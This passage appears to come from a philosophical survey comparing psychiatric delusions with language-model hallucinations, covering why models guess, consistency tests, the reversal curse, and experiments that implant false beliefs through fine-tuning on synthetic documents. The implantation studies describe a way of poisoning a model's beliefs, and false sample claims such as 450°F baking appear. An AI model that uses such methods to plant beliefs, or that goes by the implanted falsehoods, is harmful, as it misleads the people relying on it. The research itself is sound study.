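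In a 2010 book, Lisa Bortolotti rejects the rationality constraint. She argues that we attribute delusions and other irrational beliefs to people, and that these attributions explain and predict behaviour in the same way as attributions of rational beliefs. If the constraint implies that delusions aren't beliefs, she thinks we should give it up. In her view, delusions differ only in degree from superstition, prejudice and self-deception, which we call beliefs without hesitation.

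Smithies and colleagues also reject the constraint, but they think Bortolotti's argument fails. She argues that delusions are beliefs because they have some connection with the person's other mental states, some sensitivity to evidence, and some effect on behaviour. She distinguishes these from full rationality, which would require the belief to be well integrated and well supported, and the person to give good reasons for it and act consistently with it. But suppose a man grows surer that his wife is an impostor whenever it rains. His conviction responds to the rain, which is not evidence about his wife. Smithies and colleagues argue that, to exclude cases like this, she has to require connections that make at least a little rational sense, which is itself a minimal rationality constraint.

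They add that her point about superstition and prejudice weakens her case. If the minimum is low enough for ordinary irrational beliefs to meet it, delusions that differ from them only in degree probably meet it too. If it is high enough to exclude delusions, it also excludes many ordinary beliefs, so psychiatric evidence isn't needed to refute it. They conclude that delusions fall short of good reasoning but still meet a sufficiently low minimum, and they reject the claim that delusions violate even minimal standards. Their own case against the constraint rests on imaginary patients with no such connections left.

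Bortolotti's book offers some material for a reply. In a passage that Bergamaschi Ganapini quotes, Bortolotti says that guiding action is something we want from rational beliefs, not a condition that every belief must meet. If all of her signs of belief are typical and none is necessary, she can use them as evidence without setting a minimum for each. But she would still need to say whether a patient who shows none of the signs has a belief. If he does, we need some other reason to call it one, and if he doesn't, there is a minimum after all.

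### Patients who do not act on what they say

The best argument against the view that delusions are beliefs is that some patients don't act on them. Coltheart and colleagues note that people who claim to be Jesus or Napoleon rarely try to communicate with their disciples or troops. Capgras patients don't try to find out where the missing spouse is. If Ana said that a stranger had replaced her husband but kept making dinner for two, her colleague would doubt that she meant it.

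Coltheart and colleagues reply that beliefs lead to action only together with motives, and that delusional patients often have disturbed emotions. A patient may also realise that acting on the delusion could put him in hospital. These explanations are reasonable but need independent support. If a man doesn't look for his wife because he lacks motivation, he should also be passive about other serious losses, so the explanation fails if he would ring the police about a stolen car. Fear of hospital could explain why he doesn't report an abduction, but not why he is affectionate towards the supposed impostor at home.

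Tony Stone and Andrew Young (1997) put more weight on what patients say. They argue that asking is the easiest way to find out what someone believes, and that these patients seem sincere and answer consistently. But they call this a prima facie reason, one that holds unless there is contrary evidence, and a husband's failure to look for his missing wife seems to be contrary evidence. Smithies and colleagues, who take conviction to be enough for belief, treat such assertions as conclusive evidence of belief. Schwitzgebel would say of the inactive patients, as he does of Juliet, that there may be no definite answer to whether they have the belief.

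Schwitzgebel's answer seems most reasonable for a patient who repeats the claim but does nothing else that fits it. An interpreter who says that this man believes his wife is an impostor can predict what he will tell his doctor and little else. In JK's case, attributing the belief also lets the interpreter predict her fears and her arguments. So two patients with the same diagnosis may differ in whether they believe their delusions.

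Even if we decide that a patient who doesn't act on his delusion doesn't believe it, we can still attribute other beliefs to him. He knows his address and his doctor's name, and expects the kettle to boil. Stone and Young describe such patients as having "an island of irrationality within a sea of rationality". Currie and Ravenscroft deny only that patients believe their delusions, not that they have other beliefs.

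### What case reports cannot show

Cotard delusion is rare. *Cotard Syndrome in Neurological and Psychiatric Patients* found it in one of 842 neurological patients and three of 479 psychiatric patients. Almost everything known about it therefore comes from descriptions of one or a few people, whom doctors chose to write about because their cases were remarkable. For *A Neuropsychiatric Analysis of the Cotard Delusion*, researchers searched medical records and found 18 possible cases, but excluded at least six. Three of those excluded had no evidence of the delusion, and their notes had matched the search because of remarks such as "denies Cotard delusions".

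Leafhead points out that what authors find depends on what they look for. Young and his colleagues found impaired face recognition when they tested their Cotard patients, while other authors, who had not tested for it, did not report it. The same must be true of inference and action. A psychiatrist who never asks a patient what follows from being dead will record only the assertion, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the patient drew no conclusions from it. We therefore cannot use such reports to work out what proportion of patients act on their delusions.

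The reports also make it hard to separate delusion from other causes. According to *A Rare Case of Cotard's Delusion*, doctors can expect patients who deny their own existence to stop eating, drinking and washing. Severe depression can have the same effects without any delusion, so a patient's refusal of food is weak evidence that he believes he is dead. Flach, Varga and colleagues (2026), in *Case Report*, describe an 88-year-old man who said that he was dead and had been cremated, but who was also confused and disoriented after an overdose. He kept making these claims during his more lucid periods, which suggests that confusion wasn't the whole explanation, but a single case can't separate the effects of delusion from those of confusion.

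Clinicians' use of the word "belief" is also not evidence that delusions are beliefs. Their diagnostic manual defines delusions as beliefs, so the word will appear in their notes whether or not it is correct. To test Currie and Ravenscroft's view, a researcher would need situations in which believing and imagining lead to different behaviour, such as a serious offer to help a Capgras patient search for his wife. Ordinary clinical interviews rarely include such situations.

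### Features to look for in other systems

Philosophers and psychologists who call delusions beliefs usually point to some combination of the following features:

- Patients assert the delusion with apparent sincerity, and give the same answer when someone asks again.
- They sometimes defend it with reasons, including facts about their own experience.
- Some act or react as if it were true. MyJoyOnline mentions a British man called Graham, who thought his brain was dead and visited a graveyard because it was the closest he could get to death.
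- Some combine it with their other beliefs and draw new conclusions, as the man in South Africa did.

These four features don't carry equal weight when the system is a chatbot. Doctors can usually assume that a patient means what he says, but a model's hallucination, a fluent false statement presented as fact, can easily have the first two features. Action and inference are better evidence, especially when nobody has just mentioned the claim. If a model said that a bridge had closed, we could ask it an hour later to plan a delivery and see whether it avoided the bridge. People also dispute whether a model has ordinary beliefs at all, which they don't dispute about a patient, so the same features would have to appear in its answers about bridges and train times before anyone could treat its strangest errors as isolated exceptions among ordinary beliefs.

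## Tests of false and invented statements by language models

When a user asks a chatbot for an obscure person's birthday, it will often hallucinate an exact date that is wrong. The model might have a false belief about the birthday, as the patient JK seems to have had about being dead. Or it might have no belief about the birthday and produce a date because the question asks for one. That would be a mild case of local defeat, since people have no beliefs about most strangers' birthdays either, though they usually say they don't know.

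### Why models invent facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

They trace such errors to pre-training, and argue that they would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. Their proof starts from a list in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random falsehoods that sound just as plausible. Suppose we use the model to sort this list, counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain small probability. The model's error rate when it writes will then be at least about twice its error rate when it sorts:

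error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

A model can make two kinds of error when sorting true statements from false ones, and both lead to errors in what it writes. If it accepts a falsehood as true, that falsehood has a fair chance of appearing in its writing. If it gives a true statement too little probability, the rest goes to other statements, which are mostly false when falsehoods far outnumber truths. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and a name does not indicate which is right. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is correct, and any date it writes is almost certain to be wrong.

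The argument also gives a rough minimum for how often models hallucinate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in more text of the same kind would probably be new. A model that imitates the text well will mention new birthdays about as often, and it has no way to get them right. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays in this case. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text very badly.

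Proofs like this are about imitating a source, and some don't involve truth at all. In the framework of *Innovation* (2026), which builds on earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Such results explain why models make things up, but they can't show what a model believes when it does.

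Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it, and they compare today's models to students who are always sitting an exam. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guessed 1,000 strangers' birthdays would score about three points, compared with zero if it admitted ignorance. If each wrong answer lost a point, its score would be about −995, and guessing would raise its expected score only when it had a better than even chance of being right.

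### How often 2026 models do it

Published hallucination rates for recent models vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, divides a model's wrong answers by the number of questions it either got wrong or declined to answer. On this measure, it ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowest, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent and Command A+ at 14 per cent. The commentator karozieminski, in *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, reports the company's figures for three slightly older models as 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 86 per cent for GPT-5.5.

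When GPT-5.5 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86 per cent of the time instead of declining. This doesn't mean that it got 86 per cent of all the questions wrong. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of tests that Anthropic ran without web search, reports that Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1 per cent of a set of hard factual questions right and said it was unsure about 12.9 per cent, which leaves 27 per cent wrong. By Artificial Analysis's formula, its hallucination rate on those questions would be 68 per cent. A high rate is therefore evidence that a model tends to guess, but little evidence of how many false beliefs it has.

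OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors in these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were prone to hallucination, so the results don't show how often either model errs in ordinary use. An error that recurs is a better candidate for a false belief than one that happens once, so it is useful to count repeated errors separately.

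### Asking the same question again

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question in several fresh conversations. Suppose we ask for someone's birthday ten times and get ten different dates. If the first answer was 3 July and we had attributed that belief to the model, we would have predicted the other nine answers wrongly. If the model says 3 July all ten times, attributing the belief would have predicted every answer.

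Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Grouping by meaning matters because "3 July" and "the third of July" are different strings of words but the same answer. Ten answers that all mean the same have an entropy of 0, a split of seven to three has 0.61, and ten different answers have 2.30. Some of the same researchers later developed semantic entropy probes, which estimate this value from the model's internal activity and so avoid the cost of sampling many answers. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes this follow-up.

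Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch a model's consistent mistakes. His group calls the inconsistent ones confabulations, and complains in OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that "hallucination" has come to cover almost every way of being wrong. The method's limitation is useful for our question because the consistent mistakes are the ones that might express false beliefs.

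A model that repeatedly gives the same birthday for someone might also be expressing a habit, such as answering 1 January whenever it doesn't know. Researchers can check this by asking about other people. If the model gives 1 January for all of them, it has a default guess and no belief about anyone in particular. Researchers should also vary the wording, because the model may give the same answer only to one form of the question. They have to sample randomly, since always choosing the most likely token produces the same answer every time, whatever the model believes.

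Some results fall between the two patterns. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The right answer is 1. The belief that there is more than one D predicts all ten answers, though no single number does. That would be a strange belief, since the word is in the question. The answers could also come from a failure to count that is unrelated to belief, and we can't distinguish these explanations by repeating the question.

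### Challenging the answer

A believer should keep a claim when someone merely insists that it is false, but give it up when shown good evidence against it. Someone who is only guessing has no reason to keep the claim when challenged, and a patient with a delusion keeps it despite good evidence. A good test would therefore use both insistence and evidence to challenge a claim.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, applied only the first kind, and to claims that models get right. Ganapini's theory of belief requires people to repair conflicts they notice. In conversations of up to 20 turns, the team tried to talk models out of five well-established claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Some challenges appealed to friendship and trust, and others argued that a model which has only read about the Earth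 can't know its shape, but none offered evidence about the claim itself.

All eight models available in October 2025 eventually gave up their claims or suspended judgement, usually within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors the team tested in February 2026 resisted the appeals to friendship and pointed out contradictions in what the user said, but they still gave way to the philosophical arguments. They first agreed that their confidence was only a product of training, then accepted that this applied to the claim in question, and finally withdrew it.

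These results are weaker evidence against belief than they look. The team recorded a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of five conversations. Each conversation had 20 turns, so a model had 100 chances to give way on each claim. If it gave way at random on one turn in a hundred, it would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once. The turns aren't independent, and the team found that the routes by which models gave way were reproducible, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the results. But a record of whether a model ever gave way can't show how firmly it held the claim. The team also didn't try the same conversation on people or on less important claims, and it acknowledges both limits.

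Sokol and colleagues report that no model, at the turn where it gave way, kept the claim while admitting it couldn't answer the argument. They expect people would often do this. But a model that did this would not have counted as giving way at that turn, so the finding is nearly true by definition.

It is also unclear whether the models believed the false claims they accepted or were only pretending. After GPT-4o agreed to say that the Earth is flat, it described a sun that moves across the sky like a lamp across a ceiling. Sokol and colleagues note that working out the consequences of a claim is typical of human belief. It is just as typical of make-believe, and a request to lean on a friend's judgement is close to an invitation to play along. The team excluded openly hypothetical answers, but it couldn't rule out unannounced pretence.

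If a model can be talked out of 2 + 2 = 4, as in the experiment, then its withdrawal of an invented birthday after one objection doesn't show that it never believed the date. A test of hallucinations also needs to measure how easily the model gives up a true, well-known date under the same pressure. The withdrawal is evidence of weaker belief in the invented date only if the model gives up the true date less easily.

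### False facts that researchers implant

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately put false claims into a model and measured how far the model treated them as true. This meant they knew where the claims came from, which researchers have to guess with an ordinary hallucination. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In the most successful method, another model writes tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, in which the claim is true. The researchers then train the original model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with telling the model the claim in a prompt and with editing the model's weights directly. Editing the weights worked badly throughout.

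They first measured whether the model used the claim in other tasks. They asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Both the prompted models and the models trained on documents usually answered as if the false claim were true. In one case, a false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

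The researchers' second measure was resistance to challenge. They told the models that their training had included a falsehood and asked them to answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it and often tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference. One model considered both baking temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice, and still chose 450°F.

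The contrast between the prompted and trained models fits Bratman's distinction between accepting a claim and believing it. Like a barrister who assumes her client is innocent, the prompted model reasons from the claim but stops using it when the setting changes. The trained model keeps using the claim across settings, so it does better on Friedman and Duede's test for belief.

Plausibility strongly affected whether a claim took hold. Claims about recent events did so easily, while claims that contradicted basic science were fragile. The model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model's beliefs look fragmented in Lewis's sense, with one answer guiding its calculations and another guiding its criticism. Alternatively, the model may have learned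 to use the law without believing it.

The third measure used probes of the network's internal activity. Probes that could tell true from false statements about general knowledge mostly classified the implanted claims as true, and they did so for prompted models too. In a harder test on a smaller model, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, then trained new probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues add that when a probe detects a false claim, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it. One of their probes seemed to react partly to how ordinary a statement sounded, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do.

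Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe false claims without training a new model for each one. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in a special tag before each document, and then put new claims in the tag. They counted a success only if the model acted on the claim and didn't mention the tag as its source. On simple questions, the success rate was 9 per cent before this training, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

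Sutradhar and Roger also examined the network's middle layers for words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared when the original model was given a false claim, but not in the trained model, which processed the claim much as it would a true one. Yet when a user asked whether the trained model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up the claim more often than a model trained on that claim alone. A claim can therefore pass the tests of use and internal representation but do poorly on resistance to challenge, and averaging the results into a single depth of belief would hide this difference. They also warn that their main measure is harder to trust after further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, because that training taught the model to do well on the measure.

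Treating resistance as a sign of deep belief is a problem because a rational believer who learns that authoritative sources disagree should become less confident. The model that argues back with invented support scores higher on the researchers' scale, but it does worse by the norm that beliefs should respond to evidence, so if it has a belief, that belief resembles a delusion.

### Hallucination compared with delusion

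The experiments suggest that we should compare delusions with two kinds of false statement. The first is an invented detail, such as a wrong date for Kalai's birthday, on a subject the model had little or no information about. The second is a learned falsehood, which appeared many times in the model's training data, either because researchers put it there or because it was a common misconception.

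The details that language models invent are far less fixed than delusions. RB thought he had died each time he looked at the ward clock, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave different dates for the same birthday in different conversations, and may have had no belief about the date. Falsehoods that models have learned are much more like delusions, because models keep stating them when asked again or given counterarguments.

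Conviction is harder to compare between models and patients. Models state invented details as confidently as facts, but a model that gives ten different dates for the same event assigns none of them much probability. Whether a model's stated confidence matches its probabilities is a separate question. Patients' certainty also wavers, but not between dozens of incompatible versions of the same claim. When a model has learned a falsehood, it can both state it confidently and assign it a high probability. None of this shows whether the model feels convinced, which is what Smithies and colleagues would want to know.

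Monothematic delusions concern one topic, while language models invent details wherever their training text is thin, from dissertation titles to legal precedents. Like a monothematic delusion, an implanted falsehood concerns a single topic, but training a model on it can affect the model's answers on other topics. Slocum and colleagues found that without extra precautions, their models brought up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. These findings are a reason to check a model's other beliefs before calling an implanted falsehood an isolated exception.

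JK drew conclusions from the idea of being dead, and the models with implanted claims drew conclusions about bakeries and planets. A model would probably draw far fewer conclusions from a birthday it had made up. Suppose we ask for Kalai's birthday in one conversation and his star sign in another. If the model makes up both answers, they will match only about one time in twelve. They would probably match within one conversation, because the date is already in the context, but a novelist can also keep a character's birthday consistent without believing the date is real.

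How a falsehood affects a model's actions depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that invents a precedent for a lawyer acts only by writing it, and it is the lawyer who goes to court. The oven program is better evidence that a falsehood can guide action, because the model used the false temperature for a purpose when nobody had asked about temperatures. Some patients never act on their delusions, so a learned falsehood can fit belief better than a delusion does in its effect on action.

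### Confabulation and bluffing

Farquhar's word for inconsistent errors, "confabulation", comes from neurology, where it means filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. A patient with severe memory loss who has been on a ward for weeks may tell a doctor that he went to work yesterday, then give a different account the next day. The invented birthday is much closer to this than to delusion, because it also involves a gap filled with fluent answers that change.

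The analogy is limited because the patient has lost memories that he once had or would normally have formed, while the model may never have had the information. Confabulating patients also often seem to believe what they say, at least for the moment, and a few act on it by trying to leave for an appointment that doesn't exist. So calling an error a confabulation doesn't show that no belief lies behind it. At most, it suggests that the belief was new and won't last. Confabulation and false belief can also occur together. One of Sutradhar and Roger's models defended a false claim by inventing authorities, much as the man in South Africa invented an explanation for his mother's presence.

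Kalai and colleagues' comparison with students suggests instead that the model is bluffing. A student who makes up an answer knows that he doesn't know, while the confabulating patient doesn't notice the gap in his memory. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are likely to be right. If that information also affects what the model does, for example by making it decline to answer when wrong answers lose points, then the model is more like the student. It needn't intend to deceive anyone, since training that rewards guesses could be enough to produce the habit. On this reading, the model would have no belief about the birthday but would correctly believe that it didn't know it, so inventing a date would count against its honesty and not against its having beliefs.

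## Training experiments on facts recalled in one direction only

Slocum and colleagues trained models on false claims and then checked whether the models used those claims elsewhere. Two years earlier, in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had run a similar experiment with harmless invented facts. They found that a model trained on a sentence like "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" learns to answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" but gets no better at answering "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" A person who can answer one of these questions can normally answer the other, so one might conclude that the model never had the belief.

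### The original experiments

The team needed facts that no model could have seen in training, so they had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes, continuing their training on a small amount of new text. The name always came first in one set of 30 facts, and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, because earlier work had found that paraphrases help models learn facts. A further set of people appeared in both orders, which gave the models a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed.

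When the questions followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time and the right description for a name 50.0 per cent of the time. The second figure is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the questions reversed that order, the model gave the right name 0.0 per cent of the time and the right description 0.1 per cent of the time.

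A model that scores zero could still have learned something, as when someone can't produce a name but would find it familiar. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities the models assigned to the right name and to a random name from the same set. Across twelve training runs, they found no statistically significant difference. Larger models, other training settings, a different family of models and a training set of 40,000 documents didn't help either.

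Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's mother or father 79 per cent of the time, which gave the team 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked about the same pairs from the parent's side, GPT-4 named the child only 33 per cent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The team call this evidence tentative, because they didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals. But base models without such training showed the same gap.

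The failure almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt. When the prompt contained a sentence such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and three worked examples, even the smallest GPT-3 reversed at least 96 per cent of the facts. This test is easy because the model can copy half of a sentence from the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made it harder by putting the entire training set into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, so that the model had to find the relevant sentence among thousands. It still reversed the facts almost perfectly.

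### Why training works in one direction

In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the film's title comes after her name, so training to predict the next token makes the title more probable given the name. But the network never has to predict her name from the title, so training doesn't make the name more probable given the title. Repeating the sentence only further raises the title's probability given the name.

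In one sense, the weights do contain the missing information. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives the title a probability of 0.9 after Daphne's name and 0.001 after each of 29 other names, and that all thirty people are equally likely to have directed it. By Bayes' theorem,

P(Daphne | title) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 29 × 0.001) ≈ 0.97

A researcher could work out who directed the film by asking the model about each of the thirty people in turn. But when asked directly who directed it, the model gives Daphne's name no more probability than anyone else's.

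The models might instead have failed to learn that "is the director of" and "was directed by" describe the same relation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled experiments to separate this possibility from the effect of word order, and attributed the failures to word order. Models trained on facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions.

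### Choosing the answer from a list

A model that can't produce a name may still recognise it. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six small chat models on Berglund's invented celebrities and tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. When the training sentences had put the name first, the models scored below 4 per cent on open questions that asked them to name the person who fitted a description. But they picked the right name from four options 65 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

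When asked who fitted a description, the models that had learned the description first gave the right name between 85 and 94 per cent of the time. When they had to pick the right name from four options, they scored between 22 and 31 per cent, about what they would have got by guessing.

Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' tendency to start recall from names. They prompted some of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, and the fact usually began with a name. A model trained on text that puts the name first can take each name on the list, recall its description, and compare that with the question. A model trained on text that puts the description first recalls nothing useful from the names. One such model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed a symphony called "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him, although its training text named Uriah Hawthorne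 as the composer. Longer training and practice questions didn't remove this tendency.

A model could pass the test on name-first facts by recalling facts four times in the direction it had learned, without any link from the description to the name. Lin and colleagues take success on these facts to show that models can understand that A and B are the same, but their own explanation supports a weaker conclusion.

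### Attempts at a remedy

The simplest remedy is to add the reversed sentences to the training text. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training sentences in its prompt and write rephrasings and reversals of them. After fine-tuning on the enlarged text, Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well on Berglund's celebrities as it had with all the sentences in its prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning, it had scored near zero on a test where guessing would give 25 per cent, because it always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences. The model could therefore infer the reversed fact from a sentence in its prompt, but not after ordinary fine-tuning on that sentence. People may avoid the problem by learning a fact in both directions when they first hear it, while they have both halves in mind.

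Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception. When they trained the model on facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, disguised with nonsense words, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. They attribute these reversals to related facts. A model that learns "birds include eagles" may also learn that eagles have wings, and so come to associate eagles with birds. Most of what models learn in pre-training is connected to other facts in this way, but the facts about invented celebrities are not.

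In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) cut each training text into chunks of random length, put the chunks in reverse order, and trained on both the original and reversed versions. For a model with seven billion weights, this raised the score for naming invented celebrities when given their descriptions from 0 to 99 per cent, and for describing them when given their names from 4 to 70 per cent.

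In another test, which used invented biographies, a small model trained with the method gave a person's full name from the other details 99.8 per cent of the time. When asked for only the last name, it was right 1.1 per cent of the time. Apparently it could reach the last name only by writing the first name before it. The method had linked the description to one form of answer, whereas a person who had learned the full name could also give the last name alone.

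*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a very simple network can learn to reverse facts if its training data take the right form. The paper's method raised the accuracy of a model with a billion weights on reversals from almost zero to 50 per cent.

Diffusion language models learn to fill in gaps anywhere in a text, so they get practice at predicting earlier words from later ones. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that this also weakens the reversal curse but doesn't remove it. Proposed explanations include names that the model splits into several pieces and differences in how the two directions appear in the training data.

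### One fact or two entries

A remedy for one-directional recall could give the model a single representation of the fact that it can use in either direction, or it could add a second entry that helps only with reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the internals of models to find out which happens.

One experiment compared ordinary training with two methods that hide words. In masked training, the network fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. The other method suits models that write from left to right. The model reads a copy of a sentence with some words hidden, followed by the complete sentence, and learns to predict the complete one. To predict a hidden name, it has to use the words that come after that name in the copy. The researchers showed the models most facts in both orders, so that the models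 could learn which relations were opposites, and tested them on facts they had seen in one order only.

Ordinary training produced scores near zero. The other methods did much better, though not equally well on every kind of fact:

| Invented facts | Masked training | Hidden copy, then full sentence | Either method, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
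| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The results in the last column confirm the word-order explanation. If the network never has to predict the first name in a sentence, it can't supply that name later, however many other facts it has seen in both orders. On the simple symbols, masked training worked reliably only when the team sometimes hid both names. For the other kinds of fact, the first two columns are a less fair comparison because the team used a different pretrained model for each method.

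Coda-Forno and colleagues then recorded the network's activity just before it supplied the missing name, for 20 facts in each direction. The records of a fact and its reverse were far apart, though they should have been more alike than the records of unrelated facts if the two shared a representation.

The network might still have had a standard way of turning one record into the other. In some older systems, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" gave much the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen", so roughly the same change turned the ordinary word into the royal one. The team therefore subtracted the record of each reversed fact from the record of the original, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. For the models trained with hidden copies, the classifier couldn't distinguish reversals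 from pairs of unrelated facts. For the masked models, it couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of different facts about the same person or thing. The team concludes that models trained by either method seem to store the two directions as separate entries.

This evidence is good but not decisive. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier could detect only simple, linear relationships, so it could have missed a more complicated way of reversing facts. They also recorded the network's states as it answered, when one state leads to "Daphne Barrington" and the other to the title of her film. Those states could be very different even if the network had drawn both answers from the same place.

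One way to test whether a model stores a fact as one entry or two is to change the fact in one direction and check the other. If the model has one entry, correcting its answer to "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" should also change its answers about Mary Lee Pfeiffer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* recounts that researchers have tried this by editing models' weights, and that an edit can change the forward answer without changing the reverse one. This fits the idea of separate entries, but it doesn't show that models trained with hidden words would behave the same way.

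### Frontier models

The gap is much smaller for recent models and real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. They counted a fact as stored if the model, given the Wikipedia passage up to the missing name, could supply the name more than half the time. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95 and 98 per cent of the facts.

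The models then answered questions without the passage. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of questions about its stored facts when the questions followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74 per cent when they reversed it. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reversed questions. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap shrank from nine percentage points to two.

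This doesn't prove that GPT-5 can reverse a fact that appeared in only one order in its training text. That text may well have included pages that put the band first or the bassist first, and nobody outside OpenAI can check. Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem. In Coda-Forno's 2026 tests, models given ordinary training still scored near zero on reversing such facts, though they were much smaller than GPT-5.

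When Calderon and colleagues also gave the models four answers to choose from, the reversed questions were no harder than the others. They conclude that the models have the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. Lin's results suggest caution here too, because a model that has to pick a band can recall the members of each band on the list, which uses the direction it already knows.

Reasoning helped most with facts that a model had stored. Models built to reason recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had failed to recall when answering directly, compared with at most 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues compare this to finding a name on the tip of one's tongue by thinking of related things. A model might similarly write about the Glasgow music scene until the name comes up. But it might also list several Glasgow bands and check the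 members of each, which would again depend on recalling facts in the order it had learned them.

### How people recall pairs

People learn many facts in one order and recall them in both. In 1962 the psychologists Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued that learning to pair two items creates a single association that works equally well in both directions. The rival theory is that people form two associations, one for each direction, which can differ in strength, so someone might remember one and forget the other.

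Equal average scores in the two directions don't show that there is a single association, because two separate associations could be equally strong on average. In 2002, Michael Kahana compared recall in the two directions pair by pair and found that people who could recall the second word from the first could nearly always recall the first from the second. By contrast, GPT-3 scored 96.7 per cent in one direction and 0.1 per cent in the other.

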